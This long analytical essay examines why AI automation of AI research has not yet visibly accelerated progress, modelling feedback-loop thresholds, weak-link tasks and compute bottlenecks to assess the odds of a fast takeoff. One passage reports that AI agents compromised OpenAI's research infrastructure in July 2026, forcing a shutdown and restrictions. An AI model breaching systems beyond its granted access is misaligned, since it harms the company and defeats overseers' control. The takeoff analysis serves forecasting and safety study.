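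Anthropic's last measure is the closest to the share of automation that the continuity argument depends on. Claude counts as leading a piece of work if it completes most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision, and the index weights tasks by how long people would need to do them. The share was 1% or less in February and March and 26% in August. The ratings come partly from Claude, so the exact share is uncertain, but they would have to be very wrong for the true August share to be around 1% or less.

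The share of AI-written code, which passed 80% at Anthropic by May 2026, would suggest an earlier starting date. Code output per engineer began to climb in 2025, when Claude could run code as well as suggest it. But people still directed the work closely then, and Anthropic's staff generally thought Claude's code was worse than their own until late 2025. Chan and colleagues recommend tracking how researchers spend their time and how much of a company's research budget goes to computing power instead of staff. These measures would help here because they reflect changes in the work itself.

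The date when AI could have started to speed up research depends on which kind of automation matters. AI became a useful coding assistant for many researchers around the end of 2025, but it began to do large amounts of research work with little supervision only around the middle of 2026. Most of the period covered by the capability trends came before either change.

AI companies don't seem to have waited long to use better models. Johnston and colleagues describe the use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, as nearly universal inside the company. That makes it unlikely that people are holding back from using capable AI and will suddenly adopt it later, as Christiano worried. The weakness of AI systems explains the steady trends before 2026 much better than slow adoption does.

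Researchers may still need time to change how they work. Respondents to METR's survey had used agentic coding tools for an average of only seven months. At OpenAI, agents mostly wrote research and infrastructure code in January, but by August they also gave much more technical help and monitored more training runs. Several teams that used to hold office hours for colleagues with broken experiments reported falling attendance, and one stopped holding them. The time needed to adapt could explain another few months without visible acceleration, though probably not years.

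### Choosing experiments

OpenAI's agents were still doing very little high-level planning in August, but the newer forecasts of a fast takeoff rely on AI that chooses experiments better than the best researchers. A flat trend while AI mainly writes and runs code is therefore weak evidence about what will happen once it also makes the decisions.

In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude still fell well short of people at choosing goals in both engineering and research. If the same was true at other companies, the skill that could drive a fast takeoff was weak for almost all of the time that observers have been looking for acceleration.

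Claude's judgement does seem to be improving, though. Anthropic's researchers found 129 moments in real work sessions when a colleague had taken an unproductive detour, and had Claude models suggest what to do instead. Another copy of Claude, which was given the outcome of the session, rated the model's suggestion above the human's choice 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% for the best of April 2026. The improvement over those five months is more meaningful than the 64% itself. Anthropic deliberately picked moments when people had chosen badly, so the 64% doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than its researchers.

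Anthropic also let a group of agents work on an open safety problem, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's potential in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, which cost about $18,000. They designed every experiment, though people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. But the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models, so the agents' large lead on the score overstated how much progress they had made.

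The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI's interviewees, who work with agents every day, still criticised the agents' judgement this autumn. They said that people had come up with the ideas they were asked about behind GPT-6 Astra, but that Codex had helped produce key insights for the pretraining of its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that the human advantage in ideas would last. Anthropic's results and the interviews can both be right if models are good at choosing the next step on a given question but worse at deciding which questions are worth asking.

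### How long the reply can hold

The reply is correct for the years before 2026. AI that slowed down good programmers would not have sped up research, whether a takeoff was close or impossible. A flat trend through 2025 was therefore about as likely with a takeoff coming as without one, so the 30% probability in the earlier illustration should stay at about 30%. For the same reason, sceptics are wrong to count each year in a decade of steady progress as further evidence against a takeoff.

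The reply is much less convincing for the second half of 2026. It now also implies that acceleration should appear first where AI does the most work on its own. Anthropic's faster pace fits this, and so does the lack of acceleration at Google, where people still guided most code changes. Two companies are too few to establish a pattern, especially as METR thinks other causes contributed to Anthropic's speed-up in late 2025. Later estimates move in the expected direction. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August the company considered its research significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast. Mowshowitz notes that by late September it estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

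The next table gives rough estimates of when an effect should become visible across the whole industry, assuming that AI raised research labour by a fixed factor in June 2026, when OpenAI's agents began to work more hours than its people. The estimates use a trend of 17 ECI points a year and two of the earlier sets of assumptions about how much labour matters. In the low-importance set, the exponent on labour is 0.4 and algorithms supply 42% of progress. In the high-importance set, the exponent is 0.55 and algorithms supply two thirds of progress.

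| Gain in research labour | Importance of labour | Points above the old trend, December 2026 | June 2027 | June 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Low | 1.1 | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| 2 | High | 2.6 | 5.3 | 10.5 |
| 4 | Low | 2.6 | 5.3 | 10.6 |
| 4 | High | 6.5 | 13 | 26 |

The margin of error for a single model is about ±3.5 points, so a fourfold gain in labour should be noticeable by mid-2027 even if labour matters little, while a twofold gain might not be noticeable until 2028. Delays between research and release would push these dates back by some months. A flat trend in December 2026 would be weak evidence against all but the largest effects.

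OpenAI is a poor place to look for acceleration in the second half of 2026. In July, AI agents compromised its research infrastructure. The company shut down the service it used for training, then restored it with tight restrictions, and paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. It later moved much of the computing power to other models, which kept the total nearly constant, but slow progress that autumn could easily be due to the safety measures rather than weak agents.

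Supporters of the reply could keep moving the starting date. In 2025 they could have said that coding agents were too new, and in 2027 they could say the same of AI that chooses experiments. Each claim would be partly true, because every new ability takes a while to affect research. To avoid this, they would need to say in advance what level of automation ought to be enough to speed up progress. Anthropic's index is a natural standard. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by the researcher Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads the company's internal research by the middle of 2027 and comes close to full automation by the end of that year. If Claude leads most of the work by then and progress has still not sped up a year later, it would be hard to argue that AI was too weak or too new.

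In the earlier illustration, if heavy use continues until the end of 2027, a coming takeoff might by then have only a 20% chance of producing no visible acceleration. Seeing no acceleration would then lower the probability of a takeoff soon from 30% to about 9%. The same observation in 2025 should have left that probability almost unchanged.

The reply also implies that a takeoff would be harder to see coming. If usefulness stays near zero until models are fairly reliable and then rises steeply, much of the acceleration will come in a short period near the end of partial automation. Someone who explains the lack of visible acceleration before 2026 this way should expect less warning than Christiano did, and should take a modest acceleration at one company more seriously than its size alone would justify.

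## Thresholds for self-sustaining acceleration

Weak AI systems explain the steady trends before 2026, but AI has since taken on a good deal of research. People who still expect a fast takeoff can reply that feedback has to pass a threshold first. If each improvement in AI leads to further gains larger than itself, progress keeps speeding up even without more people or chips. If the gains are smaller, the effect fades with each round, so AI could do much of the research without causing an explosion. Yudkowsky makes the same point with a comparison to the first nuclear reactor.

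The threshold could depend on the overall strength of the feedback, or on a few tasks that AI can't yet do and that hold back everything else. The two possibilities imply different amounts of acceleration today.

### How the feedback loop works

Cunningham and colleagues model the loop using algorithmic efficiency, the capability of AI models, and research effort, which combines human researchers, AI agents and computing power for experiments. Better algorithms make models more capable with the same training compute. More capable models increase research effort, which further improves the algorithms. Diminishing returns weaken this loop, because researchers find the easy improvements first and each new one takes more effort.

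The strength of each link is an elasticity, the percentage change in an output caused by a one percent change in an input. Acceleration sustains itself if

(return to research) × (response of effort to capability) × (response of capability to efficiency) > 1

The product on the left is the loop strength. Its first term, the return, is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort once progress has settled into a steady pace, so it already includes diminishing returns. With a return of 0.5, effort would have to quadruple to double efficiency.

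Cunningham and colleagues also write the condition in terms of a "total elasticity", which is easy to confuse with the loop strength. Let a be the response of the rate of discovery to research effort, b its response to the efficiency already reached, and m the product of the last two terms in the condition above. Then

total elasticity = b + a × m

loop strength = a × m / (1 − b)

The total elasticity and the loop strength pass 1 at the same moment, but otherwise they differ. If m is 0.6 and a and b are both 0.5, the total elasticity is 0.8 and the loop strength is 0.6. If m stays the same but a is 0.3 and b is 0.7, the total elasticity rises to 0.88, while the loop strength is still 0.6.

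A loop can also pass the threshold for a while and then weaken. Suppose two processes each use half of the training compute, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI makes that process ten times as efficient, the total compute needed falls to 55% of what it was. Further improvements to that process can never bring the total below 50%. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes growth spurts and think they are likely, since AI is much better at some parts of model training than at others.

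### How strong the loop is today

Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1 because they estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year. They use 6.5 for the response of capability to efficiency, based on a comparison of models' ECI scores with their training compute. At this value, doubling training compute adds about 4.5 ECI points, and they assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency does the same. If efficiency triples and training compute grows 4.5-fold each year, the ECI should rise by about 17 points a year, which matches the recent trend.

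Nobody has measured the remaining term, the response of research effort to capability, but the other two terms determine how large it would have to be. If 1 × x × 6.5 must exceed 1, then x must exceed about 0.15, which means one extra ECI point would have to make research at least 15% or so more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would pass the threshold if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 raised its research productivity by more than about 15%.

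Their rough estimate of the actual figure is 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which dates from when AI gave engineers no clear benefit. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold uplift. Spreading that gain evenly over 16 points gives ln 4 / 16 = 0.087, or about 9% per point. The loop strength is then 1 × 0.087 × 6.5, or about 0.56. Each time efficiency doubles, the better models raise research effort by 48%, but effort must rise by 100% for the next doubling to arrive as quickly.

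This estimate is fragile. Each row of the next table changes one assumption.

| Change to the calculation | Loop strength |
|---|---|
| No change | 0.56 |
| Uplift is twofold instead of fourfold | 0.28 |
| Labour makes up only half of research effort | 0.28 |
| The whole gain came with the last 8 of the 16 points | 1.13 |
| Algorithmic efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year | 0.47 |
| Algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year | 1.18 |

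The first two changes are well justified. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and they note that a gain in labour raises research effort by a smaller factor. The survey was also about Claude Mythos Preview, but a different model had the 16-point lead.

However, an average over 16 points hides any recent increase. AI helped very little at the start of the period, so the latest points have probably added more than 9% each. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is still below the threshold but seems to be getting stronger. Chan and colleagues cited this calibration when they wrote that productivity gains were approaching the threshold, so the two papers aren't separate evidence.

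Together with a response of 6.5, the tenfold growth rate would imply that the ECI rises by about 25 points a year, but it actually rises by 17. Lowering the response to match the actual rise reduces the loop strength from 1.18 to about 0.8.

Cunningham and colleagues also suggest a way to estimate the missing term without surveys. Older data on the trade-off between better models and more computing power per answer imply that one ECI point is worth about as much as running 15% to 30% more copies of the AI. If companies spend their money sensibly, an input's share of the research budget shows how much research effort depends on it. So if running AI agents takes 10% of the budget, an extra ECI point raises research effort by 1.5% to 3%, and the loop strength is only 0.1 to 0.2. To reach the threshold, agents would have to take at least half of the budget. Companies don't publish this share,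 but Cunningham and colleagues think it is still low.

Loop strength since early 2025 seems more likely to have averaged between 0.1 and 0.6 than near 1, though it could be well above that average for the newest models. In a note for METR, two of the team, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, describe the calibration as "very loose" and a first draft, and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

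### Feedback below the threshold

Feedback that is too weak to sustain itself still speeds up progress. Let n be the growth that people and chips would produce without any feedback, g the total growth and L the loop strength. Feedback adds L × g, so

g = n + L × g, which gives g = n / (1 − L)

With a loop strength of 0.56, progress eventually becomes 2.3 times as fast as it would be without feedback. This assumes that the number of researchers and chips keeps growing as before and that the loop strength stays constant.

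| Loop strength | Long-run speed of progress compared with no feedback | A seven-month doubling time becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 6.3 months |
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 5.6 months |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 4.2 months |
| 0.56 | 2.3 | 3.1 months |
| 0.8 | 5 | 1.4 months |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.7 months |

A threshold therefore explains the absence of an explosion much better than the absence of acceleration. The reactor comparison has the same weakness, because many fissions still occur in a reactor just below the threshold. If each fission causes an average of 0.999 further fissions, a single fission started by a stray neutron leads to a chain of about 1,000 before it dies out.

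Davidson, Halperin and colleagues find the same pattern in a model of the whole economy (*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*). Growth becomes explosive once AI has automated 13% of the tasks in every sector, but it has already doubled by the time AI has automated 8%. Those percentages are low because the model leaves out bottlenecks, and they don't apply to AI research alone. But they suggest that growth should accelerate a lot well before it becomes explosive.

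If the loop strength is only 0.1 or 0.2, the acceleration is hard to detect. Naam's estimate is roughly in this range, since he thinks the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. A loop this weak would explain the flat trend, but it would also make a fast takeoff soon less likely, because loop strength would have to increase greatly within a few years.

A stronger loop could also have had little visible effect so far if it became strong only recently. The speeds in the table are long-run values, and progress takes time to reach them. More capable models raise research effort, which improves the algorithms, which then have to produce the next gain in capability. In the model of Cunningham and colleagues, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, g_A, changes according to

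change in ln g_A per year = a × (growth of research effort) − (1 − b) × g_A

Historical data give only the ratio a / (1 − b), the return to research, so the speed of adjustment is uncertain. The next table assumes a return of 1 and shows a slow case, where a and 1 − b are both 0.3, and a fast case, where both are 1. Without feedback, algorithmic efficiency would triple each year and training compute would grow 4.5-fold. The loop strength starts at zero and rises to 0.56, either at once or evenly over a year.

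| Rise in loop strength | Adjustment | Speed of progress after six months | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At once | Slow | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| At once | Fast | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Over a year | Slow | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Over a year | Fast | 1.1 | 1.3 | 2.0 |

If the loop began to strengthen with the heavy use of agents in mid-2026 and rose gradually, progress in December 2026 would be at most about 10% faster, which almost nobody could see in the data. By the middle of 2028, it would be between 30% and 100% faster. So a recent rise can explain why the trend has been flat so far, but it can't explain another two years of a flat trend unless the loop is also weak.

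Crossing the threshold might not be visible either. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) describes the loop with a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for infections, which compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which research gets harder. When the number is above 1, an extra gain in capability grows over successive rounds of development, but the length of each round limits how quickly. If a round takes six months, the extra gain needs at least 3.6 years to double when the number is 1.1, and at least ten months when it is 1.5. More chips and people can also produce fast progress on their own, even when the number is well below 1. A benchmark trend alone therefore can't show whether AI development has crossed the threshold.

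Burtsev also shows that assessing companies one at a time can be misleading, because they learn from one another. Suppose two companies each have an internal reproduction number of 0.6, and each also gains 0.5 from the other's advances. Neither could sustain an acceleration alone, but together they have a reproduction number of 1.1. An estimate based on Anthropic's staff and models could therefore put Anthropic below the threshold when the industry as a whole is above it.

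### The last tasks that AI can't do

The other kind of threshold depends on which tasks are left for people. By Amdahl's law, those tasks, which economists call weak links, limit the overall speedup. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises work, going back to Aghion and colleagues in 2017, in which AI could in principle produce runaway growth but the parts of the economy that are hard to improve keep growth within bounds. According to *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), the economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti find that automation leads to explosive growth only if it removes all the weak links.

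*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) applies this idea to AI research. Its formula for total research effort depends on how many of the tasks AI can do, how much AI labour is available, and how well extra work on one task can make up for too little work on another. The next table applies this formula to a company whose AI systems can supply 100 times as much labour as its human researchers. The last column uses Tadepalli's central estimate of how far tasks can substitute for each other, an elasticity of 0.61.

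| Share of tasks AI can do | Research effort if tasks can't substitute (people alone = 1) | Research effort with partial substitution |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| 50% | 2 | 5.5 |
| 80% | 5 | 33 |
| 90% | 10 | 68 |
| 95% | 20 | 91 |
| 99% | 100 | 101 |

If tasks can't substitute for each other, Amdahl's law applies in full, and going from 90% to 99% automation speeds up research far more than all the automation before it. Trends could look ordinary until quite late and then change within a few months. This version of the reply explains a missing acceleration better than weak feedback does, because AI has little effect until it automates the last tasks.

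If researchers can partly substitute some tasks for others, research effort will have risen more than fivefold by the time AI can do half of the tasks, and outsiders would probably notice. Kwa found that Anthropic's staff moved towards work that needs more code, which suggests that researchers can make such substitutions to some extent. This makes an abrupt change at the very end less likely and fits Christiano's expectation that people will be adding little by the time they drop out.

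Tadepalli's main result is that a software intelligence explosion doesn't require AI to do every task, but the share left to people has to shrink quickly enough and AI systems have to become cheaper to run. If AI takes on more tasks without becoming cheaper, the company spreads the same computing power over more tasks and gets no more AI labour. The tasks left to people limit progress if only the cost falls. He expresses each requirement as a return that must exceed 1.

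He estimates 3.45 for the range of tasks (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for the cost of running AI (0.45 to 2.52). In 49% of his simulations, both exceed 1. He stresses that this is not the probability of an explosion, because the inputs are so uncertain and the model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments.

The estimate of 3.45 looks too high for 2026. Tadepalli infers the automated share from METR's time horizon, and in his calibration each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work. If the horizon keeps doubling at its recent pace, the human share should fall by almost two-thirds in five months. By Anthropic's index, the share of research and development work that Claude did not lead fell only from about 99% to 74% between March and August 2026. With that slower pace, his formula gives a return of about 0.96, just under the threshold. The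 comparison is rough, since Claude may be able to do tasks that staff don't yet trust it to lead, and the pace of automation has been rising. Still, the last tasks to be automated could delay an explosion for longer than the time horizon suggests.

If these tasks are mostly choosing goals and judging results, as Anthropic's reports suggest, then a fast takeoff depends on AI getting better at what it currently does worst. This version of the reply allows for a fast takeoff despite a flat trend, but it gives no reason to expect one soon.

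### After full automation

Once AI can do all of the research, research effort grows in proportion to efficiency, because the same chips can run more AI researchers. The loop strength then equals the return to research. Cunningham and colleagues' value of 1 would put fully automated research exactly at the threshold.

Chan and colleagues use higher estimates, from work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill on three subfields of AI. The central values for the return (which they call r, a letter that Ord uses for a different quantity) range from 1.2 to 1.9. The underlying estimates average about 1.39. The earlier example of shrinking doubling times uses this value, and in that example AI progress becomes ten times as fast in about a year and a half.

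The result depends heavily on how far the return is above 1. The table below extends Chan and colleagues' calculation to other values of the return. As in their average, each doubling of efficiency makes further improvements about twice as hard to find, and the first doubling takes 4.5 months.

| Return to research | Length of each doubling compared with the one before | Efficiency gain needed for tenfold speed | Time to tenfold speed |
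|---|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | 113% | Never reached | Never reached |
| 1.07 | 95% | About 200 trillion-fold | 7 years |
| 1.2 | 87% | 100,000-fold | 31 months |
| 1.39 | 76% | 370-fold | 17 months |
| 1.9 | 54% | 13-fold | 9 months |

A return just above 1 therefore passes the threshold without producing a fast takeoff. At 1.07, Tadepalli's central estimate for running costs, software would have to improve about 200 trillion-fold before progress became ten times as fast, and it would almost certainly reach some limit first. A 370-fold improvement is much more plausible, since it is only eight or nine doublings.

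The estimates are too uncertain to distinguish these cases. The 90% intervals for the three subfields are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so two of them include values below the threshold. The table's value of 0.83 is for computer chess and comes from a set of published estimates that Tadepalli compares. Chan and colleagues note that the true return could be lower than estimated, because past software gains may have depended on rapidly growing computing power. They add that it could also be higher, because most estimates leave out improvements made after pretraining, and because very capable AI researchers may be worth more than any number of mediocre ones.

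Their calculation also starts from today's pace and leaves out the immediate jump that full automation could cause. Forethought separates this jump from self-sustaining acceleration. A company that suddenly had millions of automated researchers would make faster progress even if the return were below 1, but the speed-up would fade as research got harder. So a fast takeoff doesn't strictly require self-sustaining acceleration. A large enough jump could compress several years of progress into one before the speed-up faded, provided the new researchers had enough computing power for their experiments.

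### Friction in the loop

In *Lossy self-improvement* (Interconnects, 2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that friction will keep the feedback from AI to AI development too weak for a fast takeoff. He accepts that AI is becoming central to AI development, expected 2026 to feel like a huge step, and thinks AI might soon be able to replace most remote workers. But he expects progress to look closer to linear than exponential in hindsight, for three reasons.

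Lambert's first reason is that AI is good at improving one number at a time, such as a model's error on a test, while the best researchers balance many goals at once. He says the later stages of training are difficult mostly because researchers must get the last 1% to 3% of performance without making the model worse at something else. During his PhD there was great excitement about software that would automatically search for better model designs, but it never changed his job.

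Lambert also thinks that each additional agent helps less than the one before. A researcher gains a lot from three or four agents, but few people could think of 300 or 400 useful tasks for agents every day. Agents built on the same model also tend to try the same ideas. Finally, people will keep deciding which projects get billions of dollars' worth of computing power, though he considers this a minor obstacle.

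Cunningham and colleagues describe an experiment in which METR had an AI agent try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, and compared its costs with those of human contributors. The agent found its first improvements cheaply, but its results levelled off after it had spent a few thousand dollars. People kept finding improvements for roughly $2,500 per 1% of extra speed. The agent's results come from a single run, so they are weak evidence of how newer models or large teams of agents would do.

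Friction alone doesn't rule out an explosion, because a loop can lose part of every gain and still be above the threshold. How much it can lose depends on the return to research. If fully automated research would have a loop strength of 1.39 without friction, losing 28% of each gain would bring it down to the threshold of 1. The loss needed would be 17% at a strength of 1.2 and 47% at 1.9. Losses of that size are quite plausible, given how often agents' work fails when people check it. But Lambert doesn't estimate them, so his argument makes an explosion less likely without showing that the loop will stay below the threshold.

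His forecast of nearly linear progress requires much more friction than that. A loop strength of 0.9 is below the threshold, yet it would eventually make progress ten times as fast. Friction could explain both the missing acceleration and a future without a fast takeoff only if it kept loop strength very low, perhaps 0.2 or less, even after AI had taken over most of the research.

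## Computing power as the limit on research speed

AI research also needs chips, because nobody can tell from theory alone whether a new training method works and researchers have to test it on a real model. If AI agents write the code for an experiment in an hour instead of a week but the company's chips are busy, the experiment still has to wait. Extra research labour doesn't add chips, so in that case it may do little to speed up progress.

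Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI put 10% of its research and development compute into the final training of released models and 90% into experimental work. People who expect a fast takeoff can therefore argue that AI has made researchers more productive, but that a shortage of chips has limited the pace of research. But chips would still be scarce after AI had taken over all the research, so the same limit could prevent a fast takeoff.

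### How easily labour can replace computing power

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. It is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs that a cost-minimising company uses when their relative price changes by 1%. Suppose researchers' wages rise by 10% relative to the price of compute. If the company responds by using about 20% more compute per researcher, σ is 2. If it uses only about 5% more, σ is 0.5. Inputs are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. When σ is zero, the company needs them in a fixed proportion, like taxis and drivers.

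A standard formula for research output F, with experimental compute K and research labour L, is

F = [γ K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

where γ is the weight on compute. When σ is 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ). The exponent of 0.4 on labour in the earlier calculations is this case with γ at 0.6. The next table holds compute fixed and gives both inputs equal weight.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Output with 2 times the labour | With 10 times | With 1,000 times | Ceiling with unlimited labour |
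|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 0.83 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 3.2 | 32 | None |
| 2.58 | 1.5 | 4.6 | 330 | None |

A tenfold rise in labour makes research 4.6 times as productive if labour replaces compute easily, but less than twice as productive if the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 0.5. With twice the labour, which may be roughly where the leading companies are now, every value of σ from 0.5 upwards gives nearly the same output. The elasticity therefore has little effect on how much acceleration we should see today, though it has a very large effect on what happens after full automation.

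The value of 0.7 comes from Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, which makes the best-known case that compute would stop a software intelligence explosion. Economists originally estimated this value for labour and capital in American manufacturing. At that value, Epoch AI expects an explosion to stop before software efficiency has improved tenfold. It adds that, of all software fields, AI has had the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest software progress, each around three- to fourfold a year. This suggests that experiments matter, but it doesn't rule out replacing them with labour.

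Epoch AI also uses a version of the continuity argument. It argues that software libraries, laboratory equipment and coding assistants have automated large parts of research over the years, with rather marginal benefits. It concedes that this mostly shows how research tasks depend on one another, and that all of its evidence is of low quality. Factories are a poor guide to AI research, where a clever researcher can replace a large experiment with a small one.

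### Two answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity using data from four AI companies. The data cover DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024, for a total of 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. For each observation, they estimated the number of staff, average pay, the rental price of compute and the amount of compute used for research. Some of the pay figures come from financial statements and the rest from sources such as job advertisements and salary websites.

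A company that keeps its costs down will use more compute per employee when employees become more expensive relative to compute. If H is the number of staff, w their pay and r the price of compute, then

ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/r) + constant

so the slope of a line through the data is the elasticity. Whitfill and Wu got 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which would make compute and labour easy to substitute.

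They then allowed for the possibility that experiments have to grow with the largest models, since a method that helps a small model may do nothing for one a thousand times its size. Progress may therefore depend on how many experiments a company can run near the size of its frontier models, which is determined by research compute divided by training compute. With this change, the estimate fell to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A true elasticity can't be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, more researchers would add nothing unless the company could also run more near-frontier experiments.

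The answers differ because compute became much cheaper relative to wages, but frontier models grew so fast that an experiment of nearly their size became more expensive relative to wages. Companies bought so much compute that its share of their spending grew. If an input is getting cheaper, a growing share suggests that companies can easily use it in place of more expensive inputs, but if it is getting more expensive, a growing share suggests that nothing else can replace it.

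Both estimates are uncertain. The 2.58 drops to 1.49 if the data start in 2020, and to 0.89 with another way of calculating compute prices, which would imply complements rather than substitutes. The near-zero estimate stays between −0.77 and 0.13 in every check, but this stability may be an artefact. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company and year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Training compute therefore appears on both sides of the second equation, and the number of near-frontier experiments never changes. They warn that this estimate "could be badly wrong". Cunningham and colleagues' paper, which Whitfill and Wu also worked on, calls these findings inconclusive.

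The choice between the two estimates decides whether a software intelligence explosion is plausible. In their model, algorithmic efficiency A improves at the rate

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F^λ

Here θ is a constant, φ is how past discoveries affect the next ones, and λ allows for researchers duplicating each other's work. After full automation, labour grows in proportion to A while compute stays fixed. Progress becomes explosive under these conditions:

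| Elasticity of substitution | Condition for an explosion | Left-hand side with φ = 0.5, λ = 0.7, γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | φ + λ > 1 | 1.2 |
| Exactly 1 | φ + (1−γ)λ > 1 | 0.85 |
| Below 1 | φ > 1 | 0.5 |

The example corresponds to a return to research of 1.4, close to the average estimate in the discussion of loop strength. It produces an explosion only if σ is above 1. If σ is below 1, an explosion requires discoveries to make later ones so much easier that a fixed team of humans would eventually cause an explosion without any AI. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible.

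### What experiments could measure

Ho and Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) that more statistical analysis of existing records won't settle the question. The records leave out much of the academic work that companies build on, and they reduce software progress to an average growth rate. The usual model was also built for economies in which inputs grow by a few per cent a year, whereas an explosion would multiply research labour many times within a few years.

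They also estimate that compute makes up about two thirds of research spending. If σ is 1 and companies spend sensibly, the return to research falls to a third of its value when labour grows and compute doesn't. The average return then falls from 1.39 to 0.46, and the highest of their central estimates falls from 1.9 to 0.63, which puts all of their central estimates below the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration.

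Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much each group discovers. They also propose taking algorithms that work in small training runs and testing them in large ones. If the gains carry over, researchers can do most of their work in small runs, and compute limits them less. But a test at frontier scale needs as much compute as training a frontier model, which only a few companies can afford.

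Cunningham and colleagues suggest varying both labour and compute at random, perhaps with AI agents in place of extra staff. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Their answers could show how much each input matters now, but would be too imprecise to reveal much about σ. With equal weights, doubling the staff raises output by 33% if σ is 0.5 and by 47% if it is 2.58, and managers cannot guess accurately enough to tell these apart.

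A larger change in compute would be more informative. If a company kept its staff but cut their compute to a tenth, output would fall to 10% of normal at a σ of 0, 18% at 0.5, 32% at 1 and 46% at 2.58. The AI 2027 forecasters roughly estimate that output at leading companies would fall to 40% of normal. That would mean labour can make up for much of the missing compute, but the estimate is based on only six people's answers.

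*An apple picking model for AI R&D* is much more pessimistic about experiments in the next year or two. AI agents probably can't yet do all of AI research, so returns to their work would diminish in any test, even if a later model could keep making progress. This is a good objection to using today's agents as a stand-in for fully automated research, but it applies less to experiments that vary the compute of human teams.

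### The same limit after full automation

This reply's ability to explain the missing acceleration depends mainly on γ, the weight on compute. Suppose AI has doubled research labour and algorithms supply 42% of progress. If labour were the only input, overall progress would be 42% faster. With equal weights on labour and compute and a σ of 1, it would be 17% faster. Keeping σ at 1 but raising the weight on compute to 0.9, it would be only 3% faster, which is too small to see in the data. The next table shows how software progress would respond to larger increases in labour at this weight.

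| Elasticity of substitution | Software speed with 2 times the labour | With 10 times | With 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.06 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 1.07 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| 2.58 | 1.09 | 1.6 | 28 |

Unless labour replaces compute very easily, a compute shortage severe enough to hide today's gains would leave software progress at most twice as fast with a thousand times the labour, which is far short of a fast takeoff. So the reply supports the sceptics' conclusion. The premise that full automation would be explosive holds only in the last row, where labour contributes little at first and a great deal later.

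That row is consistent, but spending data don't support it. A weight of 0.9 implies that companies spend about 90% of their research budgets on compute, but Ho and Whitfill put the share at 59% to 75%. Recent progress at Anthropic is also evidence against such a severe compute shortage. With a σ of 0.7 and a weight of 0.9, even unlimited labour would make overall progress only 12% faster. METR's assessment implies that AI has already made Anthropic's progress about 60% faster, or about 26% after allowing for extra research compute.

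Even someone who thinks compute explains the flat trend should become somewhat less confident in a takeoff. Suppose the compute limit is equally likely to be tight or loose, and the probability of a takeoff soon is 10% if it is tight and 50% if it is loose. The overall probability is then 30%. Suppose also that the probability of seeing no acceleration is 90% under a tight limit and 60% under a loose one. Seeing none then raises the probability of a tight limit from 50% to 60% and lowers the probability of a takeoff from 30% to 26%. These numbers are illustrative, but the probability of a takeoff falls as long as a tight limit makes both acceleration and a takeoff less likely.

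### Ways around the limit

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives the fullest answer to Epoch AI. Each of its arguments can reconcile a flat trend now with a fast takeoff later only if it applies after full automation but does not apply yet.

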